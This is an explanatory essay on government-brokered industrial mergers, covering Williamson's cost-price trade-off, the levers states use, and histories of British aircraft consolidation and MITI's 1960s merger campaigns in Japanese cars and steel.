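# State-brokered mergers in strategic industries, and proposals to merge American AI labs

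## What a state-brokered merger is

A state-brokered merger is a combination of competing firms that a government proposes, finances or makes a condition of doing business with it. Since 1957 governments have pressed makers of aircraft, steel, cars, computers, chips and weapons to combine, usually because ministers thought each domestic firm was too small to match a foreign rival. The merged firm is often a national champion, meaning one that a government favours so that it can compete with foreign firms. Since 2023 some writers have proposed that the United States similarly combine its frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, into one project that the government leads or controls.

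Governments can bring about a state-brokered merger directly or indirectly, as David Spector and two other economists explain in a background note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009). The British government acted directly in 1967, when it acquired the country's fourteen largest steel companies and combined them into the British Steel Corporation. A year later it acted indirectly, using research subsidies to bring several computer makers together as one company, ICL. In 2006 the Spanish government supported a merger of two energy companies, Gas Natural and Endesa, to keep Endesa from coming under foreign ownership, but the merger did not happen.

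In an ordinary merger the owners negotiate because each expects to gain. Nicholas Stacey, who ran a London firm of merger brokers, described one ordinary merger and one state-brokered merger in a paper for the United Nations, *Policies and Institutions to Promote Industrial Reorganization and Mergers* (1972). In the first, a family firm that made salad dressing and mayonnaise joined a younger firm that sold Christmas hams and puddings. The two owners arranged the merger in a little over four months, without public money. In the second, a state body called the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation decided that three British makers of ball bearings should become one company, and it kept pursuing the merger after one of them had left the talks.

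Nationalizing a single firm differs from a state-brokered merger because it changes the firm's owner but not the number of competitors. British Steel was both a nationalization and a merger. A government can also create a national champion without a merger, as Brazil did when it founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969.

A research consortium is a joint research body whose member firms stay independent and compete in the product market. It can end duplicated research while leaving buyers several sellers to choose from, but it does not eliminate duplicated factories.

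### The case for merging

The government's case rests mostly on economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit as output grows. Suppose two aircraft makers each spend £600 million designing an airliner and each sell 100 of them. The design cost is then £6 million per aircraft. If they merged and sold 200 aircraft of a single design, it would be only £3 million. But some airlines that preferred the abandoned design may buy a foreign aircraft instead. If the merged firm sells only 120, the design cost is £5 million per aircraft, and most of the saving is lost.

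Takeshi Iiyama, an official at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), made the wider argument for mergers in a paper for the same United Nations meeting, also titled *Policies and Institutions to Promote Industrial Reorganization and Mergers* (1972). Some research programmes cost more than any one Japanese firm could finance, and rival firms tied up money and skilled people by duplicating each other's work. A merged firm could also close its least efficient plants and make longer runs of fewer products, which industrial planners call rationalization.

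Iiyama argued that the firms would not merge on their own, even if the gains were large, because each feared for its market share and so would not be the one to open talks. This is a real argument for a broker, but not for giving the broker power to compel a merger, because bringing reluctant firms into talks doesn't require that power.

Spector and his co-authors break the case into four assumptions: firms become more efficient as they grow; competition alone does not produce large enough firms; firms have too little incentive to merge, or merger law stops them; and governments can tell which firms to combine. They find weak support for all four. On the second, they cite a theoretical result by the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro. In their model, a merger that only shifts production to cheaper plants and removes duplicated fixed costs always raises prices and lowers output, even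 where it raises total welfare. This is because in a competitive market the cheaper plants would already have taken the business. If expensive plants are still running, competition was already weak, and the merger weakens it further. The result does not cover mergers that let firms pool know-how or spread the cost of new inventions over more sales, which are the gains governments most often promise in aircraft and computers. Moving production to cheaper plants is therefore a poor argument for a merger, and the argument that merging improves research needs evidence from actual cases.

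### Williamson's trade-off

A merger can cut costs and raise prices at the same time. Oliver Williamson's *Economies as an Antitrust Defense* (1968) showed how to weigh the savings against the higher prices.

Suppose that in some industry the price and the unit cost are both 100 and buyers take 1,000 units a year. The firms merge and, facing less competition, the new firm raises the price to 110. Sales fall to 900. The buyers of the other 100 units valued them at between 100 and 110 each, since they paid the old price but refuse the new one. They lose 5 a unit on average, or 500 in total. Economists call this a deadweight loss, because nobody receives it. If the merger also cuts the firm's costs by about 0.56 on each of the 900 units it still makes, it saves 500. A cost saving of little more than half of one per cent therefore offsets a 10 per cent price rise.

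Williamson's general rule is that the merger yields a net gain if

*cost saving > ½ × k × elasticity × (price rise)²*

with the saving and the price rise both written as fractions. Here *k* is the ratio of price to unit cost before the merger, and the elasticity is the percentage fall in sales for each one per cent rise in price. With both equal to 1, a 10 per cent price rise calls for a saving of 0.5 per cent and a 20 per cent rise for 2 per cent. (The example gives 0.56 because the firm makes its saving on 900 units and not on 1,000.) The price rise enters as a square because it fixes both how many units go unsold and how much buyers lose on each. Small price rises therefore do little damage by this measure. If a merger saves 5 per cent, the price must go up by more than 20 per cent before the balance turns negative, even where the elasticity is 2.

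This is usually taught as an argument for mergers, and it is a strong one if buyers' losses and the firm's gains count equally. The buyers of the other 900 units now pay 10 more for each, or 9,000 in all, which is eighteen times the deadweight loss. The calculation leaves out this 9,000 because the firm gains exactly what the buyers lose. Williamson himself pointed out that even a slight preference for the buyers could reverse the result. If the firm saves 1 a unit, or 900 in all, the merger produces a net gain of 400. But a government that counts money taken from buyers as worth 5 per cent more than money added to profits must subtract 450, which turns the gain into a net loss of 50.

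When the state is the buyer, as with fighter aircraft, taxpayers pay the 9,000. American merger guidelines are stricter than Williamson's test for this kind of reason. They require savings large enough to cancel the price rise completely, as the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains in *antitrust and mergers efficiencies*, and the saving of 0.56 would be far too small to do that.

The example also favors the merger by starting from a price equal to cost. A firm with a large development bill has to charge more than the cost of making one more unit to recover that bill. If the price were 100 and making one more unit cost only 80, each of the 100 lost sales would also have brought in a margin of 20. The loss would then be 2,500, and the saving needed to offset it would be about 2.78 a unit. That is still modest, but it is five times the first figure, and this case is closer to the industries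 that governments like to merge.

The government could fairly reply that the merged firm can charge 110 only if its customers cannot buy elsewhere. If foreign makers sell freely in the home market, a merger of two small domestic firms may not raise the price. This argument fails if the government also shuts out imports or promises to buy only from the merged firm.

The basic calculation omits several things, most of which Williamson discussed, including innovation. He considered a merger that cuts costs by 10 per cent at once but slows productivity growth afterwards. Slowing that growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year would cancel the whole saving, on his assumption that the discount rate is seven percentage points above the growth rate of output. He thought some competition helped progress at almost every stage of an industry's life, mainly because rivals try different lines of research. He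 also thought that mergers between fairly small firms rarely harmed innovation, and his evidence on concentration and invention was mixed.

Slack management can also erase a merger's expected savings, because managers who face no threat to the firm's survival can let costs rise. Williamson considered this the weakest part of his argument because he lacked data.

The model also leaves out the cost of integration, because it assumes that unit cost drops when the firms combine. In practice, the merged firm has to choose between two product ranges, close plants, pay off workers and get two sets of managers to work together. According to Stacey, the two largest British bearing makers each produced between 7,000 and 13,000 types of bearing, many of which overlapped. Sorting out that overlap takes years, while the price can go up in the first month. Williamson did note that mergers can raise costs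 because senior managers lose control as a firm grows.

A merger can also save the firm money without saving society any. Glick (2024) objects that businesses count any reduction in their own costs as an efficiency. If a merged firm forces its suppliers to accept lower prices, its costs fall, but the suppliers lose the same amount.

Finally, a firm may reach the same size without a merger. In a growing market it can expand on its own, so only the savings from reaching that size sooner count in the merger's favour. Using a discount rate of 10 per cent, Williamson calculated that a merger whose yearly savings are three times the deadweight loss is worth allowing only if the firm would otherwise need more than four years to reach that size. If the savings are twice the loss, the threshold is seven years. He saw little point in waiting in a static market. But he was wary of officials arranging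 mergers as well as judging them, and wrote that competition authorities were not designed "to function in a brokerage capacity."

### The levers

Here, a lever is a power a government uses to make firms merge. Most governments use several at once, and each lever depends on something the firm cannot easily get elsewhere.

A government that buys most of an industry's output can reserve future contracts for firms that have merged, as British ministers did with aircraft makers from 1957. This threatens the survival of a firm that has no other customers. A company with good export or civilian sales can refuse to merge. So can the only supplier of something the armed forces need, because ministers cannot refuse to buy it for long. The government also loses bargaining power once mergers leave only one supplier, because it then needs the firm as much as the firm needs the government.

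**Conditional loans and launch aid.** Launch aid is public money for developing a new product, which the firm repays out of sales. Like other conditional loans, it gives the state leverage over firms that cannot raise the money privately. South Korea's petrochemical industry is a current example. Ten companies signed a voluntary agreement to restructure in August 2025, but little happened for three months, according to Financial News's *The Birth of the First Petrochemical Restructuring Case* (2025). The government had warned that companies without a plan by December would lose access to state support, according to OPIS's *South Korea’s Lotte–Hyundai Cracker Merger Move Signals Deeper Petchems Shakeout*. In November, two firms agreed to combine their plants at Daesan. The ministry approved the deal in February 2026 with a package of more than 2 trillion won (about $1.4 billion), according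 to CNA's *South Korea approves first petrochemical restructuring deal as supply glut weighs*. A second merger, at Yeosu, received approval in July with about 700 billion won of support.

The Korean firms that have held out against restructuring show the limits of the government's leverage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't approves 2nd petrochemical restructuring proposal with Yeosu project* reports that three companies at Ulsan have had less reason to restructure since their earnings improved, and that they disagree about how much capacity to cut. Talks between LG Chem and GS Caltex have dragged on over the value of their plants, and the American oil company Chevron, GS Caltex's second-largest shareholder, complicates any decision, as 이 (2026) reported in *석유화학 구조조정 다시 시동…'여수 1호' 승인 임박*. None of these firms has had to defy the government, because a firm that can pay its bills can often hold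 out by continuing to negotiate.

**Licences and foreign exchange.** Where the state rations foreign currency, or must approve every purchase of foreign technology, officials can hold up the imports of a firm that refuses to merge. The firm cannot lawfully bypass them, but it can look for domestic suppliers or wait for the controls to end, when officials would lose this leverage.

**Administrative guidance** is advice from a ministry that has no legal force but that firms follow because the ministry controls things they need. MITI was the best-known practitioner. Iiyama described the ministry as encouraging firms and the firms as cooperating voluntarily, but his paper also lists the loans and tax relief that went with it. Korea's government also calls its petrochemical programme voluntary, and The Korea Times' *Gov't approves restructuring plan for Yeosu petrochemical complex* (2026) puts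 the word in quotation marks. A firm that refuses risks less favourable treatment the next time it applies for something, so guidance is weakest against firms that no longer need to apply.

**Relaxed merger control.** Merger control is the law under which an authority can block a merger that harms competition or place conditions on it. A government can suspend or bend this law, but that matters only if the firms already want to merge. The competition authority may also resist. When Korea's Fair Trade Commission cleared the Daesan merger in August 2026, it found that the number of sellers of two common plastics would fall from four to three. It required the merged company to keep domestic price changes within the range of export price changes for five years, and to keep supplying every grade that Korean customers ask for, as 이 (2026) reported in *석화 구조조정 '대산 1호' 조건부 통과…NCC 통폐합, 경쟁제한 문턱 넘어*.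 This is an example of Williamson's problem, because the industry ministry wanted the merger for its lower costs while the commission worried about its effect on prices.

**State shareholding.** A government that buys enough shares in a company can vote for a merger itself instead of persuading the board. In the bearings case, the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation bid for a company that held 60 per cent of one of the three makers. Pollard, the maker that had walked out, defended itself by finding a friendlier partner, a Swedish-owned rival that agreed to take a 15.6 per cent stake. The corporation then backed a takeover offer to Pollard's shareholders, which Pollard's board recommended after the bidder revised its terms. Parliament later restricted government share purchases. Stacey notes that under the Industry Act of 1972 the government could buy shares only with the company's consent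 and, outside the assisted regions, no more than half of them.

**A statute** can order a merger outright, or take the firms into public ownership so that they can be combined afterwards. This lever depends less on the firms' consent than any other. Opponents have to resist while the bill is before the legislature, or else in court, where owners can contest the act's legality or the price they receive. A later government can also reverse what the statute did. In the United States, existing statutes limit what a president could do without new legislation.

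### What would have happened otherwise

Many state-brokered mergers ended badly, but it is hard to tell whether the firms would have done better had they not merged.

A merged company's record alone can't show whether the merger helped, because that depends on what would have happened to the separate firms. Suppose a government merges two computer makers that each lose £50 million a year, and the new company loses £60 million a year and closes after eight years. If the separate firms would both have closed after three years, the merger cut their combined annual losses and kept the business open five years longer. If one of them was about to recover, the merger harmed a sound business.

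Governments make this worse because they tend to broker mergers between firms in industries that are already in trouble. Yeochun NCC, one of the companies in the Yeosu merger, came close to default in 2025, before any restructuring. If the merged company failed in 2030, comparing it with a healthy chemical firm would reveal very little about the merger. Stacey thought it nearly impossible to monitor the benefits of concentration across an industry, and suggested comparing one large firm with the rest of its industry instead. Spector and his co-authors warn about that comparison in the OECD note, because the rest of the industry is the wrong benchmark if firms merge when their prospects are poor.

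Success is no easier to interpret, because a merged firm in a booming market may prosper despite the merger. Statistical methods can help when there are many mergers to compare. For a single merger, the useful evidence is the firms' order books and debts just before it, and the later history of any firm that refused to join.

The same caution can become an excuse, because a minister can always claim that things would have been worse without the merger, and nobody can prove otherwise. The claim deserves weight only if the minister names the alternative, and leaving the two firms alone is rarely the only one. The same public money might have funded a research consortium, helped bring in a foreign partner or paid for an orderly closure.

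## British aircraft makers, 1957 to 1977

In the late 1950s about twenty British companies competed to build aircraft. By the end of 1977 one state-owned company, British Aerospace, made most of the country's aeroplanes and guided missiles. Ministers brought about the first mergers, between 1957 and 1960, mainly by controlling aircraft orders. In 1966 they tried to negotiate another merger and failed. Parliament imposed that merger by statute in 1977.

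### The order book as a lever

The pressure to merge began with the Defence White Paper of 1957. Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, announced in it that Britain would stop developing new manned fighters, as he expected missiles to take over much of their work. As a result, the government abandoned a supersonic bomber, a supersonic fighter and a research aircraft, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. Most of the industry's business was military, so the firms suddenly had much less work to share.

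Aubrey Jones, the Minister of Supply, took the problem to the Cabinet that July in a secret memorandum, *The Aircraft Industry* (Ministry of Supply, 1957). He compared British and American military orders for transport aircraft. The American forces had ordered more than 850 of the military version of Boeing's Stratocruiser airliner, while the Royal Air Force had ordered 20 Britannias and 13 Comets. An American maker could therefore spread its development costs over a long run of military orders before it sold anything to an airline.

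Jones thought the British industry had to shrink, but he wanted the remaining firms to be richer, with better factories and better sales organisations abroad. He advised ministers to use their "power both of persuasion and of contracts" to produce fewer and larger firms. As this succeeded, he expected the firms to pay for more of their own civil aircraft. He also wanted the air force and the state airlines to agree on common types where they could, so that a new aircraft would start with a bigger home order, which mergers could not provide.

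The air force wanted a replacement for its Canberra bomber, and in September 1957 ministry officials called the heads of the aircraft firms to Whitehall and told them that only a consortium could win the order, according to the company history *British Aircraft Corporation*. With so many other projects gone, few firms could ignore this. Vickers-Armstrongs became the prime contractor and English Electric its subcontractor, according to BAE Systems' *British Aircraft Corporation*. Their aircraft, the TSR-2, was a supersonic bomber designed to fly at low level.

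When British European Airways (BEA), a state airline, wanted a short-range jet, the government again pressed the bidders to form larger groups. De Havilland set up a joint company, Airco, with two smaller makers, Hunting and Fairey, while Bristol joined Hawker Siddeley in a rival bid. Ministers preferred the rival bid because it had more money behind it, according to Airport Spotting's *The Hawker Siddeley Trident and Its Variants*, but they let BEA negotiate for de Havilland's design, which became the Trident. They also wanted an assurance that the companies would develop it entirely at their own expense, according to Hansard (1958).

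The condition on BEA's order led to the formation of Airco, a consortium to win that order, but it lasted only about two years. By the end of 1960, de Havilland belonged to Hawker Siddeley, Hunting to the new British Aircraft Corporation, and Fairey to Westland.

### Sandys's five groups

Sandys became Minister of Aviation in October 1959 and began talks with the firms about a general reorganisation. On 15 February 1960 he told the House of Commons that the regrouping was nearly complete (Hansard, 1960). He had suggested five groups: two to make airframes and guided weapons, one to make helicopters and two to make engines. The government would concentrate its orders on these five, though it might still buy from other firms to meet specialised needs or for reasons of public policy.

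Sandys also promised launch aid for civil aircraft. He said the government might share the risk of building some aircraft before airlines had ordered them, so that makers could offer earlier delivery. When an MP asked whether the government would also buy shares in the groups, Sandys said no, so the state would carry part of the risk without getting a vote on how the merged firms organised themselves.

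The first airframe group was the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), which combined the aircraft businesses of Vickers, English Electric and Bristol and soon bought 70 per cent of Hunting. The second was Hawker Siddeley, which had owned Hawker, Avro, Gloster and Armstrong Whitworth since 1935 and now added de Havilland, Blackburn and Folland, as the Avro Heritage Museum's *Avro Name Replaced by Hawker Siddeley Aviation Ltd* records. Westland became the helicopter group by taking over Saunders-Roe, Fairey and Bristol's helicopter business. Rolls-Royce and Bristol Siddeley made the engines.

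The government had no estimate of what this would achieve. According to Hansard, when an MP asked how many extra exports had resulted, a minister replied that the effect "cannot be quantified" but should be good in the long term.

Oliver Stewart, an aviation writer, attacked the new arrangement in *Requiem for an Aircraft Industry* (1960). Sandys had already moved to another post, and his successor wanted to spend less. Firms that had merged in return for promises of support found that the next minister could cut it, and they could hardly undo the mergers. Stewart also thought the government had punished Folland, which made a light fighter called the Gnat. He wrote that the ministry went years without ordering it in quantity, then bought thirty Gnat trainers once Folland had joined Hawker Siddeley. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove his charge, since a trainer meets a different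 need from a fighter.

### Handley Page stays out

Handley Page, which built the Victor bomber, was the best-known firm to refuse to merge. Victor Goodhew, the local MP, later told the Commons that the company had lost an air force order for transport aircraft to Hawker Siddeley's Avro 748 solely because it had stayed independent. Neil Carmichael, a junior minister, replied that the government had treated the company fairly (Hansard, 1970). Yet three days earlier Carmichael had said in a written answer that it was "long-standing policy" to place major airframe design work with either Hawker Siddeley or BAC (Hansard, 1970).

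Handley Page survived for ten years outside the groups. Its last hope was the Jetstream, an 18-seat airliner. In 1966 the company received launch aid for the project, its first government assistance since the reorganisation. By June 1969 it had firm orders for 91 aircraft but had delivered only nine, and its costs had risen sharply. Goodhew partly blamed the effort spent on a special version for the United States Air Force. The company called in a receiver that August. An American buyer took it over but then stopped paying, and the factory closed in March 1970. Well over a thousand people lost their jobs. Hawker Siddeley took on the work of converting Victors into tankers, which Goodhew valued at between £20 million and £30 million.

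Handley Page's failure is weak evidence of what would have happened to the other firms without mergers, because it was partly a result of the government withholding orders from the company for refusing to merge. The Jetstream also suffered more from high costs and delays than from weak demand, and Scottish Aviation later continued making it.

### How far the firms combined

At first, the merger that formed BAC changed ownership more than operations. Vickers and English Electric each held 40 per cent of its shares and Bristol held 20, and the factories went on making their existing aircraft under the old names. BAC did not bring the separate aircraft companies into one operating company until 1963, and even then each became a division at its old site, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Aircraft Corporation*. It combined its guided weapons businesses more fully that year. In 1966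 BAC and Hawker Siddeley together still had 68,000 workers in 22 factories making 20 types of aircraft, according to The Press' *B.A.C. Merges with Hawker* (1966). Sandys had argued that a complex modern aircraft needed an enormous design staff, which small firms could not assemble, but BAC lost some of the benefit of its larger staff by keeping the old divisions apart.

The mergers had little to do with the new groups' poor airliner sales in the 1960s. Vickers and BAC built 54 VC10 long-range airliners, while Boeing built more than 800 of the rival 707. Hawker Siddeley sold 117 Tridents, while Boeing sold well over a thousand 727s (MiGFlug, *Hawker Siddeley Trident*, 2026). The state airline BOAC had already chosen the VC10 by July 1957. De Havilland first designed the Trident as a larger aircraft, and American Airlines showed interest in it, but BEA asked for a smaller one in 1959, before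 Hawker Siddeley took over de Havilland. Key Aero's *De Havilland’s last airliner design* attributes the Trident's delay to bureaucracy and design changes. It entered service two months after the 727.

The best-known success, the Harrier, is also hard to credit to Sandys's reorganisation. The fighter, which could take off vertically, came from Hawker, which had by then belonged to Hawker Siddeley for a quarter of a century.

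The One-Eleven, a short-range jet, is better evidence for the mergers. It grew out of a Hunting project that BAC enlarged and launched in 1961. BAC sold more than 200, and Hunting would have struggled to finance such an aircraft alone. The TSR-2, the aircraft for which the government had originally required a merger, counts against the mergers. The Labour government cancelled it in 1965 because its costs kept rising. BAC survived on One-Elevens and export orders for its military aircraft, and BAE Systems describes BAC's factories as still stretched to capacity after the cancellation.

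Jones had also predicted in 1957 that larger firms would increasingly pay for their own airliners. By 1966 the opposite had happened. Fred Mulley, Labour's Minister of Aviation, told the Commons that the industry now expected the government to find most or all of the risk capital for every major new civil project, according to Hansard. The government had spent a record £345 million in the industry in 1965. The mergers had not produced the self-reliant firms that Jones wanted, though they may have slowed the industry's growing dependence on government money, since airliners had also become more expensive to develop.

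### Plowden and the merger that failed

In December 1964 the government asked a committee under Lord Plowden to decide what place the industry should have in the economy. While the committee was sitting, the economist Keith Hartley published *The Mergers in the UK Aircraft Industry, 1957-60* (1965), which examined the firms' reasons for merging and how government policy had developed. The committee reported in December 1965 that the basic problem was a home market too small to cover the initial cost of modern aircraft. It saw little prospect of much higher sales if the British industry worked alone, and recommended joint projects with other European countries.

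The committee also proposed that the state take shares in BAC and in Hawker Siddeley's airframe business. It thought merging the two would save money but wanted to wait until it was clearer how much work they would have. Aubrey Jones, now a member of the committee, dissented on the shareholding.

Mulley did not want to wait, and when he opened the debate on the report in February 1966, he said that falling orders pointed to one main airframe company (Hansard, 1966). The government had been sharing contracts between the two groups to keep both busy, often regardless of which was better suited to the job. He called this "Buggins' turn", a British expression for giving everyone a turn. As a result, the country was paying for two groups without getting much competition between them.

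Robert Carr, for the Conservatives, proposed placing each order on merit and seeing what happened. He thought both groups could still do more to combine their own parts, and that a forced merger might only put separate units under a new name. He also argued that a government with shares in the industry would lose some of its independence as the main customer. The objection was a good one, because a shareholder that cancels an aircraft reduces the value of its own investment. Carr's alternative would at least have let the better group win, though the other might have closed.

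In November 1966 Mulley announced that the government would seek a single airframe company and take a substantial minority stake in it. One industry official thought the stake might cost £50 million to £70 million. The two companies agreed to negotiate. When an MP asked why they could not use private capital to merge, Mulley said he could not explain it.

The talks stalled over price. Neither business had its own stock exchange listing, so the two sides had no market value to start from. After the pound was devalued in November 1967, Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, suspended the talks but insisted that a merger was still desirable, according to Hansard (1967). The talks had not resumed a year later. BAC was also less vulnerable than its founding firms had been in 1957. The Science Museum Group says the success of the One-Eleven and a large defence contract with Saudi Arabia made BAC's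 owners unlikely to sell.

### Rolls-Royce and the 1977 nationalization

Meanwhile the engine makers had merged without a government plan. Rolls-Royce bought Bristol in 1966, mainly to get Bristol Siddeley. Bull (1966) noted in *In the Air* that people had generally expected the two airframe groups to merge next. Mulley welcomed the purchase, although it left Britain with one large engine maker and Sandys had wanted two.

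Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in February 1971 because of the cost of developing the RB211, an engine for Lockheed's TriStar airliner. It had agreed to supply this difficult new engine at a price that did not cover its costs, so there is little reason to blame the merger for the bankruptcy. But the merger left the government with fewer choices, because no other British company could take over Rolls-Royce's military engines. The Conservative government nationalized Rolls-Royce, although it disliked rescuing companies. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, calls the nationalization forced and unwelcome, but judges that finishing the RB211 was an excellent investment in the long run.

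Labour revived the airframe merger after it regained office in 1974. On 29 April 1977, the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act nationalised BAC, Hawker Siddeley's aircraft and missile companies and the much smaller Scottish Aviation, and merged them into British Aerospace. BAC opposed nationalisation. The earlier talks had failed over price, but the Act let ministers take over the company without first agreeing a price with its owners.

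### Shallow mergers or a small market

One view is that the mergers came too late and did not go far enough. The dates support the first claim, because Vickers and de Havilland had settled the main features of the VC10 and the Trident before the groups existed. The mergers therefore could not have prevented Britain from spreading its effort over two airliners that sold poorly. BAC's separate divisions and the 22 factories support the second claim. A deeper merger would probably have saved money, but it would have left the air force with one design team to choose from.

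The other view, Plowden's, is that the market was too small for any structure to succeed. If one perfectly merged British firm had made a single airliner and won every sale that went to the VC10, the Trident and the One-Eleven, it would have sold a little over 400 aircraft, less than a quarter of Boeing's sales of the 727 alone. That assumption is very generous, because the three aircraft served different routes and many of the airlines would have bought American instead.

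Nahum argues instead that the ministry's patronage delayed the growth of an entrepreneurial culture, since very few projects could go ahead unless the state covered the financial risk. Stewart had made a similar complaint in 1960. If they are right, using orders and launch aid to bring about mergers made the problem worse, because it taught firms to attend to the ministry before their customers. The Trident fits this explanation, since de Havilland shrank it to suit a state airline. The One-Eleven is a counterexample, as BAC put a good deal of its own money into it.

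The evidence favours Plowden's view as the main explanation. The clearest comparison is between the TSR-2 and the Tornado, a later strike aircraft that BAC developed with German and Italian companies from 1969. BAC was still a group of divisions at their old sites, but the partners built almost 1,000 Tornados because three countries' forces bought it. The Tornado was also smaller and less ambitious than the TSR-2, which made it easier to afford.

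## Japan's cars, steel and computers, 1961 to 1973

In the 1950s MITI, Japan's industry ministry, relied on its power to decide which companies could import goods, license foreign technology and borrow cheaply from the state. It had no orders to offer carmakers or steelmakers that merged, as British ministers had for aircraft firms. In the 1960s Japan opened to trade and then to foreign investment. MITI wanted mergers because it feared that small Japanese firms would fail once foreign rivals could enter, but the opening also removed most of its power and left it with little to use against firms that refused.

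### What MITI controlled

Allocating foreign currency was MITI's strongest means of influencing companies. Under a law of December 1949, the government collected all foreign currency and distributed it through a budget, and MITI drew up the part for imported goods (Okazaki 2017, *Development state evolving*). In the 1950s the ministry divided 70 to 80 per cent of this money firm by firm, so it could reward companies that exported or bought new equipment. In 1954 the government cut the allocation for foreign cars, which worked as an import quota.

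The state also lent money through the Japan Development Bank, founded in 1951. Okazaki finds that during the 1950s the bank made more long-term loans than private banks did. The state let companies in favoured industries write off new equipment faster, which postponed their taxes.

Foreign companies needed approval to invest in Japan, so many could earn money there only by licensing their technology. Nissan licensed technology from Austin, and Hino from Renault. IBM wanted permission to send its Japanese subsidiary's profits home. MITI relented in 1960, and in exchange IBM licensed its basic patents to Japanese computer makers and delayed making computers in Japan for two years (Shimamoto 2021, *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*).

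In 1959 the International Monetary Fund and Japan's trading partners began pressing the government to end these controls. The cabinet adopted a timetable in June 1960, and by August 1963 the government had freed 92 per cent of imports, according to *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship* (Genther, 1990). That figure overstated the change, because it weighted each product by its imports in 1959, so goods that the controls had kept out counted for little. The government ended the currency budget in April 1964. It freed imports of passenger cars in October 1965, but kept foreign investors out of the car industry until 1971.

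The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, who wrote the best-known account of the ministry, *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), thought the merger campaign was partly an attempt by officials to keep control of the economy. According to Genther, Johnson believed they feared that open trade would leave MITI without a function.

### Three groups of carmakers

In May 1961 MITI proposed sorting the carmakers into three groups. According to Toyota's *Liberalization of Car Imports*, each group would have two or three companies, with one group making ordinary cars in large numbers, another sports and luxury cars, and the third minicars. No company would be allowed to make cars outside its group. The plan named no firms, but Genther thinks it would probably have left only Toyota and Nissan making ordinary cars.

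Officials believed the car industry suffered from "excessive competition", meaning too many firms shared the market for any to reach an efficient size. Toyota and Nissan made 83 per cent of Japan's passenger cars in 1950 but only 59 per cent in 1960, and by 1964 there were eleven makers. The economist Martin Bronfenbrenner argued in 1966 that the government had caused the problem, because firms that expected protected profits kept adding capacity. If he was right, opening the market would have reduced the number of firms without MITI's help.

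The carmakers' presidents sat on the committee that examined the plan. In December 1962 the committee recommended mergers, fewer models and limits on new manufacturers. The presidents then balked at applying these recommendations to their own companies. One explained that on the council he was a member, but "when I return to my company I am president."

MITI meanwhile sought legal powers. Its bill for designated industries covered cars, tyres, petrochemicals and special steels, among others. It would have let the ministry use tax relief, loans and exemptions from the competition law to promote mergers and shared production. The government sent it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, in March 1963. The session ended in July without a vote. The government brought the bill back that October and again in 1964, but the Diet did not consider it either time.

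Honda, the largest motorcycle maker and a major exporter, was the bill's most famous opponent. It did not yet make cars, so the new rules would have shut it out. It hurried to show a sports car and a light truck at the Tokyo Motor Show in October 1962. A year later it put a car on sale before finishing the tests, and had to withdraw and redesign it. Soichiro Honda, the founder, said long afterwards that MITI had delayed his plans by at least a year, but the threat of a ban had made the company start sooner.

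Opposition from other groups, not Honda, defeated the bill. The Fair Trade Commission, which enforced the competition law, thought the bill would weaken that law. Banks did not want officials interfering with the groups of companies they financed, and the main business federation did not want MITI to have more power. Okazaki also counts the Ministry of Finance and the Socialist Party among the opponents. Even Toyota and Nissan, which stood to gain most from a limit on new entrants, stayed neutral because they disliked the amount of government involvement.

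### Prince, Nissan and Mitsubishi

After the bill failed, MITI had to rely on advice and small loans. The Japan Development Bank's loans for mergers totaled 11.9 billion yen (about $33 million), while Mitsubishi alone invested 75 billion yen in its vehicle division between 1966 and 1969. According to Genther, some thought the loans were not worth the obligation to MITI that might come with them.

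The ministry did arrange one full merger, between Nissan and Prince, a carmaker respected for its engineering but with a weak sales network. Prince was short of money by late 1964, and its bank had already tried to merge it with Mazda. In January 1965 the minister, Yoshio Sakurauchi, flew to Nagoya to offer Prince to Toyota, which declined in March. Eiji Toyoda, who later headed Toyota, recalled in the company's *Capital Liberalization and Automotive Industry Reorganization* that Toyota had more or less foreseen that Nissan would take Prince. Nissan agreed quickly, because Prince's models would give it as full a range as Toyota's. The merger took effect in August 1966, and Nissan received a loan of 8 billion yen.

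Toyoda recalled that the Fair Trade Commission approved Nissan's merger with Prince because the combined company would still be smaller than Toyota. In 1965 Nissan had 24.4 per cent of passenger car production and Prince had 6.8 per cent, a combined share of 31.2 per cent, while Toyota had 33.9 per cent. Toyoda concluded that Toyota was not free to merge with anyone. Instead, Toyota made agreements with Hino in 1966 and Daihatsu in 1967 under which each company kept its separate identity. Hino stopped making passenger cars in 1969 to concentrate on trucks, which reduced duplication with Toyota without a full merger.

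MITI was useful in the Nissan merger because it found a partner for Prince, which needed one. There is less evidence that the merger made Nissan stronger. Genther puts the combined share of Toyota and Nissan at about 60 per cent from the mid-1960s on, which is no more than the two companies and Prince held together in 1965.

MITI also backed a third large group of Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru cars. Fuji left in 1968 to join Nissan, partly because the two companies shared a main bank and partly because it feared that Mitsubishi would take it over. Mitsubishi and Isuzu continued without it, but both were strong in trucks and weak in cars, so neither could fill the gaps in the other's range. The ministry then suggested organizing all the carmakers around Toyota and Nissan. Soichiro Honda later recalled telling officials that if they wanted to give his company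 orders, they should buy its shares.

In May 1969 a vice president of Mitsubishi went secretly to Detroit and agreed to form a car company with Chrysler, which would hold 35 per cent. He announced the deal without consulting MITI. The ministry had wanted mergers partly to keep American companies out, but its two-group plan gave the smaller makers a reason to invite them in. Five months later the cabinet finally set a date for opening the industry to foreign investors. General Motors then bought 34.2 per cent of Isuzu. But the Americans did not take control. Chrysler ran short of money and stopped at 15 per cent.

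By 1972 MITI had softened its advice. In a paper for the United Nations that year, it said carmakers should exchange technology, share parts and sell jointly before they merged.

### Yawata and Fuji

The largest merger of the period was in steel. The government encouraged it, but the companies themselves wanted it. The American occupation authorities had broken up the Japan Iron and Steel Company in 1950, creating Yawata and Fuji (The Press, *Japanese Plan Steel Merger*, 1968). In 1966 the heads of the two firms agreed in principle to reunite them and told the trade minister in person, according to The Shashi's *Nippon Steel*, a company history. Yoshihiro Inayama of Yawata traced the idea to rules that had allowed his company only one additional furnace, the same number as a far smaller steelmaker. He wanted a company big enough to escape such limits.

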